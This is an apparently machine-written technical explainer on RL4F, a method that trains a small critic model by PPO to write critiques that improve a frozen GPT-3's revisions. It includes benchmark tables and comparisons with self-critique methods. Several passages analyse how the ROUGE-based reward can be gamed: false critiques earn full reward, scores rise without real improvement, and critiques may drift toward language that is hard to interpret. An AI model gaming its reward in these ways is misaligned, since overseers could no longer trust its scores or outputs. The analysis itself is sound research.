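# RL4F: training a small critic by reinforcement learning to improve a fixed language model's revisions

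## How RL4F trains a critic for a model it cannot change

RL4F (Reinforcement Learning for Feedback) is a method for improving a large language model's answers without changing the model. A much smaller language model reads the large model's first answer and writes a comment on what is wrong with it. The large model then reads the comment and answers again. Training changes only the small model, rewarding each comment according to the score of the second answer. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues presented the method in *RL4F* at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

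Some names for the parts: the large model is the *task model*, the small one is the *critic*, the comment is a *critique*, and the second answer is the *revision*. (Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score, normally uses "critic" for a network that predicts scores. RL4F has one of those too; it appears below as the value network.)

### Useful critiques, expensive critics

By 2022 there was evidence that very large models could act on criticism and smaller ones mostly could not. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) asked four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 to remove up to three specified offensive words from a sentence. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. That is a poor score for such a simple task, but the three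 smaller versions managed only between 1% and 9%.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) collected critiques of thousands of summaries from hired labelers. But labelers can't critique every answer a deployed model gives.

Retraining the large model to need less criticism was often not an option either. *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reports that most developers at the time kept their models' parameters private, for commercial reasons and for fear of misuse, and sold access through an API, an interface that receives and returns text. OpenAI did let customers fine-tune GPT-3 (train it further on their own examples), but in early 2022 they could not fine-tune InstructGPT, the version that follows instructions. Even where a provider allows fine-tuning, doing so for each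 new task produces another copy of an enormous network.

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) reduces the need for new critiques by saving users' corrections of GPT-3 in a memory and reusing them. The model writes its answer along with a sentence stating how it understood the question, and a user who spots a misunderstanding types in a correction. In one example, a user asks for a word similar to "good" and GPT-3 answers "wood", which only sounds similar. The user explains that "similar to" refers to meaning, and the system stores the explanation. When someone later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the system finds the earlier question, adds the explanation to the prompt, and GPT-3 answers "amazed". GPT-3's parameters don't change. However, the memory contains only what users have already typed, and the method relies on similar questions going wrong in similar ways. Madaan,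 Tandon and Clark, who worked on MemPrompt, later worked on RL4F.

In *PEER* (2022), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues instead trained the editing model itself. PEER stands for plan, edit, explain, repeat. The training data came from Wikipedia's edit history, which contains the text before and after each edit and, for many edits, a short comment from the editor that served as the critique. Because these comments are often vague or missing, the researchers trained additional models to write substitutes. Saunders and colleagues also trained one model to answer, critique and revise jointly. Neither approach is available to someone who can only send text to an API.

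Others had already paired a small helper with a fixed large model. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, trained a corrector that rewrites the draft itself, so the large model's own ability to revise goes unused. Li and colleagues trained a helper that reads only the input and gives ChatGPT hints, such as keywords that a summary should contain, before ChatGPT writes anything. RL4F's critic reads the large model's answer as well as the question, and leaves the rewriting to the large model.

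### Four operations

Akyürek and colleagues adopt the division of work used by Saunders and colleagues. Below, x is the question or task input, ŷ the first answer, and ĉ the critique.

| Operation | Starts from | Produces | In RL4F, done by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | x | first answer ŷ | task model |
| Critique | x, ŷ | critique ĉ | critic |
| Refine | x, ŷ, ĉ | revision | task model |
| Direct refinement | x, ŷ | revision | task model, as a comparison |

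The experiments use direct refinement as the baseline, replacing the critique with the fixed sentence "Improve the answer." A trained critic is useful to the extent that its critiques lead to better revisions than that sentence does. In self-critique, which methods such as Self-Refine and Constitutional AI use, the task model writes its own critiques.

Saunders and colleagues also included two yes-or-no judgments, one on whether an answer contains flaws and one on whether a critique helps. RL4F has no separate step for either. Its critic can write that an answer is already correct, so it also has to tell right answers from wrong ones, an ability known as discrimination.

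### Training, step by step

The critic starts as T5-large, a general-purpose language model with 770 million parameters. (The paper's text mistakenly gives "0.77M", but its chart of model sizes has the right figure.) GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is about 227 times larger.

First comes ordinary imitation. The researchers fine-tune T5-large on examples consisting of a question, a flawed or correct answer, and a critique of that answer. For summaries and action plans, people wrote the critiques; for word sorting, a program generated them. If θ stands for the critic's parameters, training raises the average of

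log p_θ(c | x, ŷ)

which is the log-probability that the critic gives to the example critique c. The result is the *supervised critic*. It has learned to sound like the examples, and the examples may be perfectly sensible remarks that do little for this particular task model. There is also plenty of data that imitation leaves on the table, since datasets of questions with good answers are much more common than datasets of critiques.

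The reinforcement-learning stage uses that data, in a loop:

1. Take a question x, a first answer ŷ and a reference answer y from the dataset.
2. Sample a critique ĉ from the critic.
3. Send GPT-3 a prompt containing a few hand-written examples of revision, then x, ŷ and ĉ. GPT-3 returns a revision, ŷ_new.
4. Score ŷ_new against y.
5. Adjust the critic so that critiques with high scores become more probable. Leave GPT-3 alone.

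The GPT-3 version here is code-davinci-002. The hand-written examples in step 3 teach it to revise on request. The prompt has room for just 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are only six examples for word sorting, three for action plans and one for summaries.

How can the critic improve when nobody can see inside the model that produces the score? The quantity to maximize is the average of R(ŷ_new, y), where R is the scoring function. A standard result in reinforcement learning gives the direction in which to move θ:

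gradient = average of R(ŷ_new, y) × ∇_θ log p_θ(ĉ | x, ŷ)

The critic's parameters appear only in the probability of the critique, so the update needs just the score and the critic's own probabilities. No gradient passes through GPT-3, and the scoring function can be a black box too. Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, make this a main argument for using reinforcement learning on text, because common measures of quality score a finished passage and provide no derivative for each word. RL4F runs on their software library, RL4LMs.

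Used raw, that formula is noisy. RL4F uses a more stable relative, PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO adds the value network, which learns to predict how much reward to expect, and it replaces the score with the *advantage* A, roughly the reward minus the prediction. A critique that does better than expected becomes more probable and one that does worse becomes less so. PPO also restrains each update. With r as the ratio between a token's new probability and its old one, it maximizes

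min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

RL4F's published settings for word sorting and action plans set the clipping limit ε to 0.2, so once a token that did well has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further brings no gain in that round. The limit matters because PPO trains on each batch of samples several times. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behavior gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint.

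A further brake applies to the whole of training. The reward that PPO sees is

R(ŷ_new, y) − β × log( p_θ(ĉ | x, ŷ) / p_0(ĉ | x, ŷ) )

where p_0 is the supervised critic, frozen as it was when this stage began. On average the second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the critic has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the price of drifting. Ramamurthy and colleagues show why one would want it: without the penalty, a model easily reaches a high reward, and its text becomes less natural. RL4F starts β at 0.01 for plans and summaries but at 0.00001 for word sorting, where drift is almost free at first. The library then adjusts β as training goes on.

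### The reward, with an example

For summaries and action plans R comes from ROUGE, a family of measures that Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, designed for grading summaries by counting the units they share with human-written ones. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest run of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. RL4F averages them:

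R = (ROUGE-1 + ROUGE-2 + ROUGE-L) / 3

The score is quick to compute, which matters when every training step needs new scores, but it is a crude measure of factual accuracy. The paper illustrates critiques with a story summary whose first draft has the hero "betrayed by his father Bill", when Bill is a friend. If "he was betrayed by his father Bill" is scored against the correct "he was betrayed by his friend Bill", six of seven words match, four of six word pairs match, and the longest common subsequence is six words out of seven. The average is 0.79, even though the fragment gets the central fact wrong.

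Word sorting allows a stricter score. The task is to put a list of words into alphabetical order, and the reward is

R = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer list)

where edit distance is the smallest number of whole-word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other.

Both reward formulas printed in the paper contain ŷ, the symbol for the first answer. Taken literally, this would make the reward the same whatever the critic wrote, so the critic could learn nothing from it. But the algorithm samples a revision to score it, and Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) state on the project page that the reward compares the revision with the reference.

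Suppose the input is "mug, greek, book, house". The correct order is "book, greek, house, mug", and GPT-3's first answer is "book, greek, house". Adding the missing "mug" takes one insertion, and the longer list has four words, so the first answer would score 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

If the critic writes "The word mug is missing" and GPT-3 puts "mug" back at the end, the edit distance is zero and the reward is 1. If the critic instead writes that "greek" is in the wrong place and GPT-3 responds with "book, house, greek", correcting the list takes two edits (insert "greek" before "house" and change the last word to "mug"), so the reward is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. If the critic wrongly writes that the list is correct and GPT-3 leaves it unchanged, the reward is 0.75.

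The reward in that last case seems generous for a critique that was false and fixed nothing, because it measures how good the revision is, not how much it improved on the first answer. The value network corrects for this. If it predicts a reward of 0.8 for this question and answer, the three critiques have advantages of about +0.2, −0.3 and −0.05, leaving out the drift penalty. Training then pushes the critic toward the first critique, firmly away from the second and only slightly away from the third.

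### Consequences of the design

Training needs a reference answer for every question, because the revision is scored against it. Once trained, the critic needs only a question and a first answer, so it can work on new questions as long as they resemble the ones it trained on. Training also requires a call to the task model for each critique the critic tries, which costs money. Li and colleagues, whose hint-writing model learns in a similar way, used only 1,000 to 4,000 training articles in their summarization experiment to limit this cost.

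The reward doesn't measure whether a critique is true. In one of the paper's sorting examples, GPT-3 had swapped "unjust" for "injustice", the critic correctly pointed this out, and GPT-3 returned the same faulty list. That accurate critique earns no more reward than no critique would have. A false critique that happened to lead to a good revision would earn full reward. The reward also doesn't distinguish a comment on the answer from a dictated replacement, and a critic that dictated whole answers would be the kind of corrector that Welleck and colleagues built. For sorting, the limit of 20 tokens per critique leaves little room for this with longer lists. For summaries, the limit is 150 tokens, enough for a short paragraph.

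Readability has no direct reward either. The drift penalty helps by keeping the critic close to its supervised version, which wrote like its examples. Akyürek and colleagues also speculate that GPT-3 may respond better to natural language than to gibberish, in which case the reward would indirectly favor readable critiques. They found that almost all the critiques for plans and sorting were grammatical, but those for summaries often repeated themselves or just called for a better answer. The paper lists the lack of any explicit safeguard for readability among its limitations.

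PPO is also the algorithm usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made chatbots follow instructions. In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and PPO then updates the model that gives the answers. RL4F updates only the critic, and its reward comes from reference answers instead of human preferences. A model already trained with RLHF can serve as the task model.

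Leaving the task model unchanged means depending on whoever runs it. Code-davinci-002 belonged to OpenAI's Codex line. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, OpenAI gave only a few days' notice before closing API access on March 23, 2023, though it promised continued support for researchers. A trained critic remains available after such a shutdown, but it learned which remarks work on one model, and they may not work as well on another.

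## RL4F on action plans, summaries and word sorting

In 2023, Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on three tasks that require rather different things of a critic. Every action plan in their data contains a mistake, which the critic has to find. Most of the sorted lists are already correct, so the critic has to recognize them and keep GPT-3 from introducing errors. Summaries fall in between, because people could find fault with most of them, but not all.

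On each task, the researchers compared RL4F with the supervised critic, direct refinement and MemPrompt, which keeps a memory of past corrections and, in their version, searches it by keyword. Gold critiques serve as the upper bound. Every method revises the same first answers. The comparison is fair to direct refinement because its prompt includes examples of answers that need no change, so GPT-3 can leave a good answer alone.

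### Action plans

In *Interscript* (2021), Tandon, Madaan and colleagues collected human comments on machine-written plans for everyday goals, such as baking a cake or going to see an alligator. The plans came from proScript, a model with 11 billion parameters, and the researchers picked about 400 that were likely to contain many errors. Crowdworkers compared each plan with a reference plan and described its worst mistake in words a five-year-old might understand. For example, the alligator plan allowed driving and getting into the car in either order, and the comment was "Get in a car before driving."

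The dataset also includes irrelevant comments, meant to test whether a model can ignore them. Akyürek and colleagues removed these comments and kept 253 examples for training, 45 for validation and 169 for testing. GPT-3 wrote one edit that inserted, removed or reordered a step, instead of rewriting the whole plan.

| Source of critique | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
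| Direct refinement | 15.8 | 0.9 | 86.97 | −1.07 |
| Supervised critic | 19.4 | 0.5 | 86.99 | −1.02 |
| MemPrompt | 16.9 | 1.9 | 87.45 | −1.18 |
| RL4F | 22.1 | 0.9 | 87.23 | −0.92 |
| Gold critiques | 40.7 | 6.8 | 89.56 | −0.69 |

BERTScore and BLEURT use neural networks to compare meanings, so a paraphrase can score well on them. Higher scores are better on both, and BLEURT scores can be negative.

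RL4F scores 2.7 points higher than the supervised critic on ROUGE-1 and 6.3 points higher than direct refinement. Over five runs, the standard deviation was 0.5 for RL4F and 1.4 for the supervised critic, so the 2.7-point difference is probably not due to chance. The ROUGE-2 scores provide little evidence, since RL4F's standard deviation on that metric was 0.4.

MemPrompt does better than RL4F on ROUGE-2 and BERTScore. Akyürek and colleagues trace this to seven test plans that are near-copies of training plans, for example with "noodle" changed to "food". The near-copies probably come from the way Interscript was made. Its creators swapped words in some goals to create pairs of situations that should share a comment. MemPrompt's memory of old comments works extremely well on such pairs but, according to the researchers, fails on the other plans.

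All the plan scores look very low, even with gold critiques. A plan with one step changed should share far more than 6.8% of its word pairs with a corrected version, so these scores probably measure only the edit. *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) scored edits that way on the same kind of data. If so, comparing the critics with the gold-critique upper bound slightly understates how good they are. *Interscript* reports that a close look at 30 plans found about two mistakes in each, but each crowdworker reported only one. A critic that points out a different, equally real mistake would lead to an edit that matches no reference, while a gold critique points to exactly the mistake that a reference edit repairs.

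GPT-3 also revised clumsily. One test plan, for going to the hardware store, begins with "pay for the items", and the person decides to go only in the next step. The supervised critic wrote, "You can't pay for groceries if you don't pay for the groceries", and GPT-3 added a second step of paying for the groceries. RL4F's critic correctly objected that the plan has people paying before they go to the store. GPT-3 responded by swapping the first two steps, so the person still pays before driving to the store.

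The same thing happened with a plan for riding the bus. RL4F's critic pointed out that one has to be at the bus stop first, and GPT-3 inserted "walk to the bus stop" after "ride the bus". Of the four plans the paper prints, RL4F's critiques led to a good edit in one and the supervised critic's in none. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that some revisions were no better than the first answer even though the critique was reasonable. A better editor seems possible, since a model that Tandon and colleagues trained on 843 such edits reached a ROUGE score of 70.6 with human comments, though on a different split of the data.

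### Summaries

The summarization data come from Saunders and colleagues, whose labelers wrote questions about short stories, Wikipedia pages and web articles, then criticized a model's answers and wrote better ones. Typical questions are about a story's plot or how a character feels about life. This is by far the largest set of human critiques in the three experiments, with 14,230 training examples and 2,658 test examples.

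| Source of critique | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refinement | 54.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 | 0.09 |
| Supervised critic | 53.2 | 46.4 | 92.9 | 0.06 |
| MemPrompt | 48.8 | 40.4 | 91.9 | 0.09 |
| RL4F | 55.1 | 48.2 | 93.6 | 0.10 |
| Gold critiques | 58.3 | 50.3 | 94.2 | 0.22 |

RL4F has the best score among the automatic methods in every column, but it beats the fixed sentence "Improve the answer" by only 0.8 points on ROUGE-1, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary across repeated runs for this task. Gold critiques add only 4 points. The supervised critic, trained on 14,000 human critiques, does no better than the fixed sentence on most measures.

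That last result fits what Saunders and colleagues had found with summaries of the same kind. Revising with a critique appeared to beat direct refinement only when the model wrote several critiques and picked the one it rated most helpful. Generating several direct refinements and keeping the best seemed to work better for the same amount of computing power. RL4F gets its small lead with only one critique per summary, but the paper doesn't compare it with several attempts at direct refinement.

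Many of the critiques were so repetitive or generic that they are hard to tell apart from "Improve the answer." One that Akyürek and colleagues quote ends, "The answer is wrong, it is wrong and should be fixed." Another sample critique, which would suit almost any summary, is that important information is missing and the first sentence should be more specific. GPT-3 added a list of rifles and manufacturers in response, and the researchers counted this as an improvement.

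The published settings suggest one possible cause of vague critiques. The critic's input is the passage, then the question, then the summary, and the software cuts off everything after the first 1,024 tokens. If the passage alone is longer than that, the critic never sees the summary it is supposed to criticize and can produce little better than a vague remark. Most of the passages that Saunders and colleagues used had fewer than 2,048 tokens, so many could have been longer than 1,024, but the RL4F paper doesn't report how many were.

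Other critiques were specific. In one story, Jeffery wants to ask out a girl called Summer, but the first summary wrongly said that Summer lacked the courage to ask. RL4F's critic wrote that the answer should mention Jeffery's uncertainty about how to ask. GPT-3 added a correct sentence about this at the end but left the wrong one in place, so the revised summary contradicts itself. Such a revision can easily score higher on a measure based on shared words.

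### Word sorting

For word sorting, a program generated everything except GPT-3's answers. It drew lists of 3 to 12 words from a lexicon of 43,000 and sorted them. To make examples for the supervised critic, it introduced an error into some of the sorted lists by moving, replacing, removing or repeating a word, or by adding a new one. It paired each of these lists with a critique describing the error, such as "The word house is repeated." It left most lists intact, with the critique "The list is correctly sorted." The supervised critic trained on 40,000 such examples. The reinforcement-learning stage used another 10,000 lists, and the test used 1,000.

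| Source of critique | Exact match (%) | Lists fully correct, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 63.7 | 637 |
| Supervised critic | 38.9 | 389 |
| MemPrompt | 57.8 | 578 |
| Direct refinement | 65.9 | 659 |
| RL4F | 66.1 | 661 |
| Gold critiques | 75.9 | 759 |

The supervised critic's feedback made GPT-3's word sorting worse. The number of correctly sorted lists fell from 637 to 389, so revision must have introduced errors into at least 248 lists that were correct at first. In one case, GPT-3 had sorted twelve words perfectly, but the critic wrote, "The word melted is placed in an incorrect position." GPT-3 then moved "melted" in front of "juices".

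Akyürek and colleagues blame the synthetic data. The program's damaged lists each contain one error, while GPT-3's wrong lists sometimes contain several, and the errors may be of other kinds. This explains why the critic would misdescribe GPT-3's mistakes. It explains the false alarms less well, because a correctly sorted list looks the same whoever sorted it, and the critic had trained on thousands of them. Probably the small model wasn't very good at checking alphabetical order, and imitation training treated a false alarm like any other sentence that differed from the example.

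Reinforcement learning discourages false alarms because the critic receives the full reward of 1 when GPT-3 leaves a correct list unchanged, and less when GPT-3 acts on a false alarm. The critic also trains on GPT-3's own lists at this stage. Afterwards, its feedback to GPT-3 correctly identified the list with "melted" as sorted.

The paper stresses that RL4F improves on the supervised critic by 27 points, or 272 lists out of a thousand. But 248 of those only make up for the supervised critic's damage to GPT-3's first answers, so RL4F's net gain over those answers is 24 lists. Direct refinement, which uses a fixed sentence instead of a critic and needs no training, gains 22. The difference of two lists, or 0.2 points, could be due to chance even if the two methods agreed on all the other lists. RL4F's critic also picks its words partly at random, so another run might well reverse the order.

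Gold critiques reduced the number of lists GPT-3 got wrong from 363 to 241. Even accurate advice repaired only about a third of the errors, so there is little room for a better critic to improve on these results.

The researchers also fine-tuned davinci, an earlier GPT-3 model, on the lists that RL4F used. It scored 55.3%, which they present as a win for RL4F even though RL4F trains far fewer parameters. But code-davinci-002 scored 63.7% without a critic, so the comparison is between two different starting models as much as between two methods.

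RL4F looks better when revision continues for several rounds. Lists that are already correct stay in the set, so the critic has to recognize them again in every round. With RL4F's critic, further rounds corrected up to seven more lists. With the fixed prompt "Improve the answer", they corrected none, and GPT-3 occasionally scrambled a correct list. Seven lists is a small gain, but a critic has the advantage over a fixed prompt here because it can signal when to stop.

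### Reading the scores

One way to compare the three cases is by the share of the gap between direct refinement and gold critiques that RL4F closes. For ROUGE-1 on plans, the share is (22.1 − 15.8) / (40.7 − 15.8), or about 25%.

| Measure | Plans | Summaries | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 25% | 20% | |
| ROUGE-2 | 0% | 51% | |
| BERTScore | 10% | 45% | |
| BLEURT | 39% | 8% | |
| Exact match | | | 2% |

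The percentages for plans and summaries depend heavily on the measure, and some rest on tiny differences (the 8% comes from a difference of 0.01). They support only the rough conclusion that RL4F covers some of the distance on plans and summaries and almost none on sorting. On plans, the supervised critic had already covered 14% by ROUGE-1, so reinforcement learning added about 11 percentage points.

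The paper has no row for unrevised plans or summaries. This may be unavoidable for plans, since an unrevised plan contains no edit to score, but the initial summaries could have been scored the same way as the revisions. Without those scores, we can't tell whether RL4F improved GPT-3's initial summaries, or whether "Improve the answer" made them worse.

Another problem with ROUGE is that it is also the reward, so a critic trained to raise it should do so whether or not the summaries improve. *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory* (2018) cites earlier work by Paulus and colleagues in which training on the reward alone produced high-scoring summaries that weren't fluent. The danger is smaller in RL4F because GPT-3 still writes the summary. RL4F also scores higher than both the supervised critic and direct refinement on both tasks under BERTScore and BLEURT, which were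 not part of the reward. This check is useful but partial, since these metrics also measure closeness to a reference text.

A reward based on shared words can still work when the references are good. *BLEUBERI* trained models to follow instructions using BLEU, a similar word-matching score, with high-quality references, and human judges found the results on par with those of models trained against a learned reward model. The action plans are the weakest case for such a reward, because a plan can be repaired in many ways and the references cover only a few.

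Akyürek and colleagues judged the critiques only by the revisions they led to, reasoning that several different critiques can lead to the same correct answer. That is reasonable for a method meant to improve answers, but it leaves open whether the critiques were true and whether GPT-3 used them. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) objects to this kind of scoring because a good final answer doesn't show that the critique caused the gain. Its method rewards a critique only if it names a real weakness, the other model acts on it, and that weakness improves.

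Two sample critiques are both close to nonsense when taken literally, but only one led to a good revision. For a plan to pick up a kettle, the supervised critic wrote, "You need to reach for the pot before you can reach for it," and GPT-3 needlessly reordered two steps. RL4F's critic wrote, "Plan tells you to reach for the kettle before you reach for it," and GPT-3 correctly removed a redundant step.

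*Semantic drift* is the tendency of a model trained toward a goal to move away from ordinary language. The researchers saw minimal signs of it in fluency and naturalness, but they did not measure drift in meaning, and a fluent sentence can still mean very little. They warn that drift could raise scores while making the critiques harder for people to interpret, and they leave measuring and preventing it to future work.

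The most encouraging result for the method comes from a test on the action plans that compared critics of three sizes, from 60 million to 770 million parameters. The average ROUGE score rose strongly with critic size under RL4F, but not under supervised training alone. This suggests that a small critic limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and that a larger one might close more of the gap. However, the test covered only three sizes on one small dataset, and no critic had more than 770 million parameters.

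Akyürek and colleagues also note that RL4F cannot take in new human critiques after training or combine the advice of several critics. They tested only GPT-3 as the task model. Nobody can now repeat the experiments exactly, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives January 4, 2024 as the final shutdown date for code-davinci-002.

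## Self-critique compared with a separately trained critic

Training a separate critic takes data and computing time, and on word sorting, RL4F's critic helped GPT-3 barely more than telling it "Improve the answer." Having the task model criticize its own answers avoids this training, but when RL4F appeared in 2023, researchers disagreed about whether self-critique works.

### Who writes the critique, and what training changes

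Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to answer, criticize and revise, mainly to help people check its work. Labelers who saw the model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more faults than labelers working alone. When a person had planted a flaw in the summary, labelers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. RL4F instead rewards its critic for improving a model's revisions, and a remark that helps a person spot a mistake may not help a model repair it.

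In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used self-critique to make training data. A chatbot answered requests meant to draw out harmful replies, criticized each reply against a principle picked at random from a list of 16, and rewrote it. In one example, the chatbot recommends an app for breaking into a neighbor's wifi, criticizes its reply as an invasion of privacy, and revises it to advise against the break-in. The researchers then trained a model on the revisions so that its first answers would be less harmful. A second stage used reinforcement learning, with a model choosing the less harmful of two replies.

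In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues prompted a model to write an answer, critique it and revise it, for up to four rounds, without any training. Three of the researchers also worked on RL4F.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoRe, a later method that trains the answering model to correct itself without a written critique. The model attempts a problem, receives a fixed instruction saying there might be an error, and tries again, which makes SCoRe a trained form of direct refinement.

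| Method | Who writes the critique | What training changes | What training relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Answering model | Answering model | Human examples |
| Constitutional AI | Answering model, guided by principles | Model that will give the answers | Revisions, then a model's preferences |
| Self-Refine | Answering model | Nothing | Nothing |
| SCoRe | Nobody | Answering model | Reference answers |
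| RL4F | Separate small critic | Critic | Example critiques, then reference answers |

RL4F has no written principles. It is the only one of the five that trains something and still leaves the answering model alone.

### The dispute over self-critique

Across seven tasks, Madaan and colleagues reported an average improvement of about 20 points. The gains were largest on tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste. For conversational replies, GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6. These scores are the percentages of head-to-head comparisons that the original and revised replies won, so the 49-point gain is the revised replies' margin over the originals.

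On grade-school math, the gain from self-critique was between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions, although about a quarter of them were wrong, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong solutions. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

The researchers also tried generic critiques such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", which are close to direct refinement. ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of programs at the first attempt, 26.0% with generic critiques and 27.5% with specific ones, so generic critiques were enough for more than half of the gain. Specific critiques mattered much more for reversing the sentiment of a review, where the score was 43.2 with specific critiques and 31.2 with generic ones.

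To argue against Self-Refine, Akyürek and colleagues wrote that in both 2022 papers the largest model did better with direct refinement than with self-critique. This overstates the papers' findings. Saunders and colleagues saw a possible advantage for direct refinement only when there were several candidates to choose from. Akyürek and colleagues attributed the supposed result to larger models' answers being harder to criticize. Larger models' answers are harder to criticize, but Saunders and colleagues found that the models' ability to criticize themselves improved faster than the difficulty increased.

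Bai and colleagues found that small models' revisions were less harmful when the model wrote a critique first. For large models, the critique made no noticeable difference, though revisions with critiques were still "always slightly better". The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the first replies. The critique probably mattered so little because the instruction to revise already listed the kinds of harm to remove.

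A few months after RL4F, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made the case against self-critique much stronger by testing it on questions with definite answers. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of grade-school math problems at first, 91.5% after one round of self-critique and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and asking the model to find problems with its answer may push it toward one of them.

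Earlier researchers had reported gains on the same benchmarks, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never changed an answer that was already right. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy on the math problems rose to 97.5%. On its own, GPT-4 mainly lacked a way to tell which answers to leave alone.

Huang and colleagues also repeated one of the Self-Refine tasks, which is to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The original prompt didn't clearly ask for all of the words, and ChatGPT's coverage rose from 44% to 67% after the critique step identified the missing ones. When Huang's team put the full requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% at the first attempt, and self-critique lowered it to 75.1%.

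Their evidence is about reasoning, and they acknowledge that self-critique may work for style or safety, where a model can judge its own answers better. That would fit most of the other results. Self-Refine did well on conversation and badly on math, and Constitutional AI targeted harmful replies, which a model can often recognize.

### RL4F's test of self-critique

Akyürek and colleagues tried self-critique on word sorting. They prompted code-davinci-002 with three example critiques, then had it criticize its own lists and revise them in the usual way. The share of correct lists fell from about 64% to 21.6%. When another GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, wrote both the critiques and the revisions, 58.6% of the lists were correct, which is still worse than not revising.

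The prompt probably caused some of this damage. It includes the sorted list but not the original, so the model could not check whether a word was missing or had changed. RL4F's critic receives both lists. Two of the three example critiques in the prompt report an error, although nearly two-thirds of GPT-3's lists were already correct. One of the example critiques is also wrong, because it puts "whimsical" at the end of a list that contains "zestful".

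RL4F's critic also had tens of thousands of training examples, while the self-critic had three. The researchers thought that a more capable model, such as text-davinci-003, might improve on its first answers. The test is good evidence that careless self-critique can do great harm, but it provides little evidence about how a trained critic compares with the best self-critique.

### Training a model to correct itself

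If poor discrimination is the problem, training might fix it. Kumar and colleagues started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was bad at correcting itself. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it solved 52.6% at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second. It had changed 4.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong.

Training by imitation helped only a little. A model trained on wrong solutions paired with right ones mostly learned to change fewer right answers to wrong ones. When the researchers added pairs in which both solutions were right, the model didn't correct any wrong answers or make any right ones wrong.

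SCoRe instead checks both attempts against the reference answer and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first, because a model could otherwise earn a high reward by giving its best answer first and leaving it unchanged. Second attempts were 11.2 points worse than first attempts before this training and 4.4 points better after it. The paper presents this as an improvement of 15.6 points. Most of that improvement comes from revisions no longer making answers worse on average, as does most of RL4F's 27-point improvement over its supervised critic.

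Kumar and colleagues also found that a model trained to correct a fixed set of first answers got better at correcting those, but worse at correcting the new answers it gave as training changed it. RL4F avoids this problem because its task model never changes, so the answers the critic trains on stay representative of the task model's answers. However, RL4F requires running two models, which Kumar and colleagues consider a disadvantage of separate correctors.

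### RefCritic: two rewards for a critic

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison between self-critique and a trained critic, because its critic starts as a copy of the model it criticizes. The experiments use two models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a version of Qwen that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of thought before answering. For each model, one copy stays fixed and solves math problems, while another is trained as the critic, which judges each solution and suggests corrections. The solver revises only if the critic judges its solution wrong.

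The critic first imitates about 10,000 critiques by a larger model. Reinforcement learning follows, with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several critiques of the same solution and so needs no value network. The reward is

R = R_j + λ × R_r

The judgment reward, R_j, is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if not. The revision reward, R_r, is the share of correct answers among eight revisions, and it counts only when the critic correctly rejects a wrong solution. If the critic rejects a wrong solution and three of the eight revisions are right, its total reward with λ = 1 is 1 + 3/8 = 1.375. If it had approved that solution, its reward would have been 0. RL4F has no judgment reward, so its critic learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones only through the effect of its critiques on revisions.

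Generating revisions takes a lot of compute, so the researchers set λ to 0 for the first 600 steps and to 1 for the next 300. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Source of critique | Qwen2.5-14B | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 14.4 | 49.1 |
| Self-critique | 14.5 | 50.0 |
| Supervised critic | 15.0 | 51.3 |
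| Critic trained with judgment reward | 18.5 | 55.1 |
| Same critic after further training with both rewards | 21.2 | 56.3 |

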